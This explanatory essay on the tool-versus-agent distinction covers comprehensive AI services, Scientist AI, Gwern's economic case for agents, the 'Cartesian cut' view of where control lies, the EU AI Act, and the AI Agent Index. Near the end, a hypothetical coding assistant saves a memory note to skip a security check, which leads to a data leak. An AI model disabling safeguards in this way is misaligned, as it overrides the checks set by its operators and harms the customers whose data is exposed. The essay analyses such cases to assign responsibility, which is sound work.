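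This definition doesn't restrict memory. D could include a log of every earlier suggestion and its result, and the program would still be a tool as long as it only displayed its answers. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* calls the proposed systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", which seems to add a restriction. It would rule out a program that rewrites its own notes only if the notes count as part of the system, since otherwise the program is editing a file and not itself.

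Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to picturing advanced AI as the mind of a single rational agent, an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. He proposes comprehensive AI services instead, which *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes as a modular collection of assistive services in place of persistent autonomous agents. His proposal restricts how developers divide up the work, whatever model each service uses. A service could keep records that help with its own task, but a memory store that carried an unfinished goal from one task to the next would make it more like the persistent agents Drexler wants to avoid.

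Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, puts more of the restriction on the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes the proposal as prioritizing models that explain the world and are explicit about their uncertainty. People could use them for science and as guardrails against highly agentic systems. But a scaffold could connect such a model to a memory store and turn its predictions into actions, so keeping the whole system non-agentic also requires limits on what people connect to the model.

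### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern argues that none of these arrangements is likely to last, because agents will outcompete tools. The first part of the argument is economic. People don't want good directions so much as they want to arrive, and a person who has to approve every step slows the system down. If the person takes a share h of the total time, and everything else becomes k times faster, then

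```
speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)
```

With h = 0.5, the speed-up cannot exceed 2, however fast the software gets. The person's share of the total time also grows as the software improves. Suppose a coding job takes an hour, of which a developer spends six minutes on approvals. If the other 54 minutes shrink to 5.4, approvals take up more than half of the total, and the company has a much stronger reason to drop them.

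Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to examine, how long to spend on a problem and how to use outside resources such as long-term memory. An agent can also behave as a tool whenever acting doesn't help, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to stop acting. This argument is only about performance, and a somewhat worse system may be preferable if its mistakes are much less harmful. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

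In a comment under Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator describes writing programs that answer a question and, once they do so reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible. The four products could change in the same way. A developer who tires of copying the chatbot's advice into the notes page would probably welcome a setting that let the chatbot copy it, and later one that let it run the build. Neither step changes the weights, so a label for the model alone wouldn't reflect either change.

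Gwern also denies that a hard boundary separates an algorithm from its environment. Google Maps only lists routes, but drivers follow them and change the traffic, which affects the routes it lists next. The chatbot could have a similar loop through its user. If the user writes down whatever the chatbot suggests, the notes page fills with the model's ideas even though a person typed every word. Whether this loop makes the chatbot an agent depends on how much the user still decides. The chatbot is a tool if the user checks each suggestion, but a user who copies everything has become part of the scaffold.

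### Control inside and outside the learned model

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* replaces the question of where the agent is with the question of where control is. Control includes setting goals, granting permissions, choosing the format of memories, deciding when to stop and recovering from errors. In the paper's terms, control is exogenous if engineers or institutions handle these functions outside the learned model, and endogenous if the model has learned to handle them. The "Cartesian cut" is the boundary between the model and the engineered software. The name comes from Descartes's division of mind and body, though the paper makes no claim about minds.

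Only text and similar symbols pass between the model and its memory, and changing a memory's format can alter behaviour even when the meaning stays the same. In a brain, by contrast, the systems that predict, remember and act are densely connected and don't have to translate everything into words.

The paper describes three ways to design AI systems:

| Pathway | Where control is | Benefits | Costs |
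|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Mostly outside, with people and institutions | Useful planning and checking without lasting power to act | Bad advice, persuasion, and people who stop checking |
| Cartesian agents | Divided between the model and the scaffold | Quick to build; logs and permissions are easy to add | Sensitive to small changes in the scaffold; errors build up over long tasks |
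| Integrated agents | Mostly inside the learned system | Potentially better at adapting to the results of their actions | Harder to audit and constrain |

The single-answer service and the chatbot are bounded services, and both versions of the assistant are Cartesian agents. The read-only setting is exogenous control, because the software blocks writes whatever the model outputs. The company could instead train the model not to edit its notes. That restriction would stay with the weights when they are used in other scaffolds, but it would be less reliable and harder to check.

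A system's category can change even when the product looks the same. Developers increasingly train models on the results of long sequences of tool use, and the paper predicts that this training will move decisions about tools, stopping and memory into the weights. If it does, the view that the model is the agent will fit future systems better than present ones, though a model with fixed weights would still need a memory store to carry new lessons between sessions. The paper's account is conceptual, and its trade-offs are partly predictions. Integrated systems are not yet used widely enough to test whether they adapt better.

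### Separate duties for models and systems

The European Union's AI Act regulates both the model and the system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no legal definition of an agent. When one company builds an agent on another's general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks), the Act treats the model and the AI system as separate regulatory objects, and the two companies can have different duties.

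Companies that provide general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also manage risk if a model poses "systemic risk", a category for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations or designated by the European Commission. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate these models and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

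The duties for a system depend largely on how it is used. The Act bans some practices, such as harmful manipulation, and requires many systems to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Stricter requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028.

The European Commission's official guidance page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, confirms that both sets of rules apply to agents, and that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as a systemic risk. So what a model can do inside a larger system can affect the duties attached to the model itself. The Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary".

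All four products would probably count as AI systems. The Act's definition covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and Nannini and colleagues take this to include accumulating memories. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so the assistant with the read-only store is covered too.

Nannini and colleagues argue that a system's duties depend on its field of use, its external actions and whose rights it affects. The label of tool or agent therefore matters little here. A simple service that ranked job applicants and remembered nothing would probably face stricter rules than the coding assistant, because recruitment is a high-risk use. Nannini and colleagues advise companies to list everything an agent can do, which data it uses and whom it affects before considering its architecture.

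In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tasks. This would bring regulators closer to the code that often controls what enters a memory store. It would do less to address a dangerous tendency in the model's weights, because that tendency could reappear under a different orchestration layer.

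### What the AI Agent Index counts

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a public database of 30 deployed products, uses the product as its unit. It records facts about each product, including its memory, and leaves out features of the underlying model. Nearly all 30 rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a list of models would have been much shorter and would have hidden most of the differences between products.

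To count as an agent, a product must work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change its environment and handle a variety of tasks. In practice, it needs write access to a computer, a choice of tools and the ability to make at least three tool calls on its own. The single-answer service and the chatbot wouldn't qualify because they only produce text. Both versions of the assistant could qualify if, like Claude Code, they could also do general tasks through code. Memory isn't one of the criteria, so making the store read-only wouldn't disqualify an assistant.

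Staufer and colleagues use words such as "pursue" as shorthand for what the software does, without claiming that the products have agency in a philosophical sense. Their criteria are meant to find systems with a large practical impact, which depends less on persistent memory than on write access.

Even a single product can be too large a unit to classify as a tool or an agent. ChatGPT Agent can answer a question in one turn and act on websites in the next, and users may not expect the change. Someone who classified each mode separately could call the first a tool and the second an agent, although both come from the same company and share an interface.

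### Who answers for a change in memory

Suppose one company develops the weights, a second sells the coding assistant, and a shop runs the assistant and owns its memory store. After three months, the assistant saves a note there to skip the security check whenever a release is late, and a faulty release exposes customers' data. The model's developer changed nothing, the assistant's seller never saw the note, and nobody at the shop asked for it.

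Staufer and colleagues describe this problem in HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where businesses set up their own agents. HubSpot and the business each control part of the result, but HubSpot can't foresee every use and the business can't inspect the model's behaviour. OpenAI is in a better position with ChatGPT Agent because it controls both the model and the scaffold and can see how people use the product.

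Under EU law, the model's developer has duties for the model, while the seller and the shop have separate duties for the assistant. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office enforces the transparency rules and the bans when one company provides both the model and the system. National authorities handle most other systems.

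None of this settles who is responsible for the note. Nannini and colleagues find that it is hard to distinguish adaptive behaviour that a provider anticipated from a "substantial modification" of the system. The seller could reasonably have expected the assistant to save notes about libraries, but it is less clear that the seller anticipated a note that turns off a security check. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

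Drift through a text store is easier to trace than drift through weights, because the scaffold can record which session wrote each note, what evidence it used and whether a person approved it. With such a record, each party could be held responsible for what it controlled. The seller would be responsible for the write rule and its default settings, and the shop for the settings it changed and the notes its staff typed. The model's developer would be responsible for the model's general tendency to write or follow dangerous notes. An administrator who had made the store read-only would be responsible for leaving the note in place.

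Who wrote the note therefore matters for responsibility, even though it doesn't affect the model's output. If an employee had typed the same note, the shop would have had a much weaker complaint against the seller.
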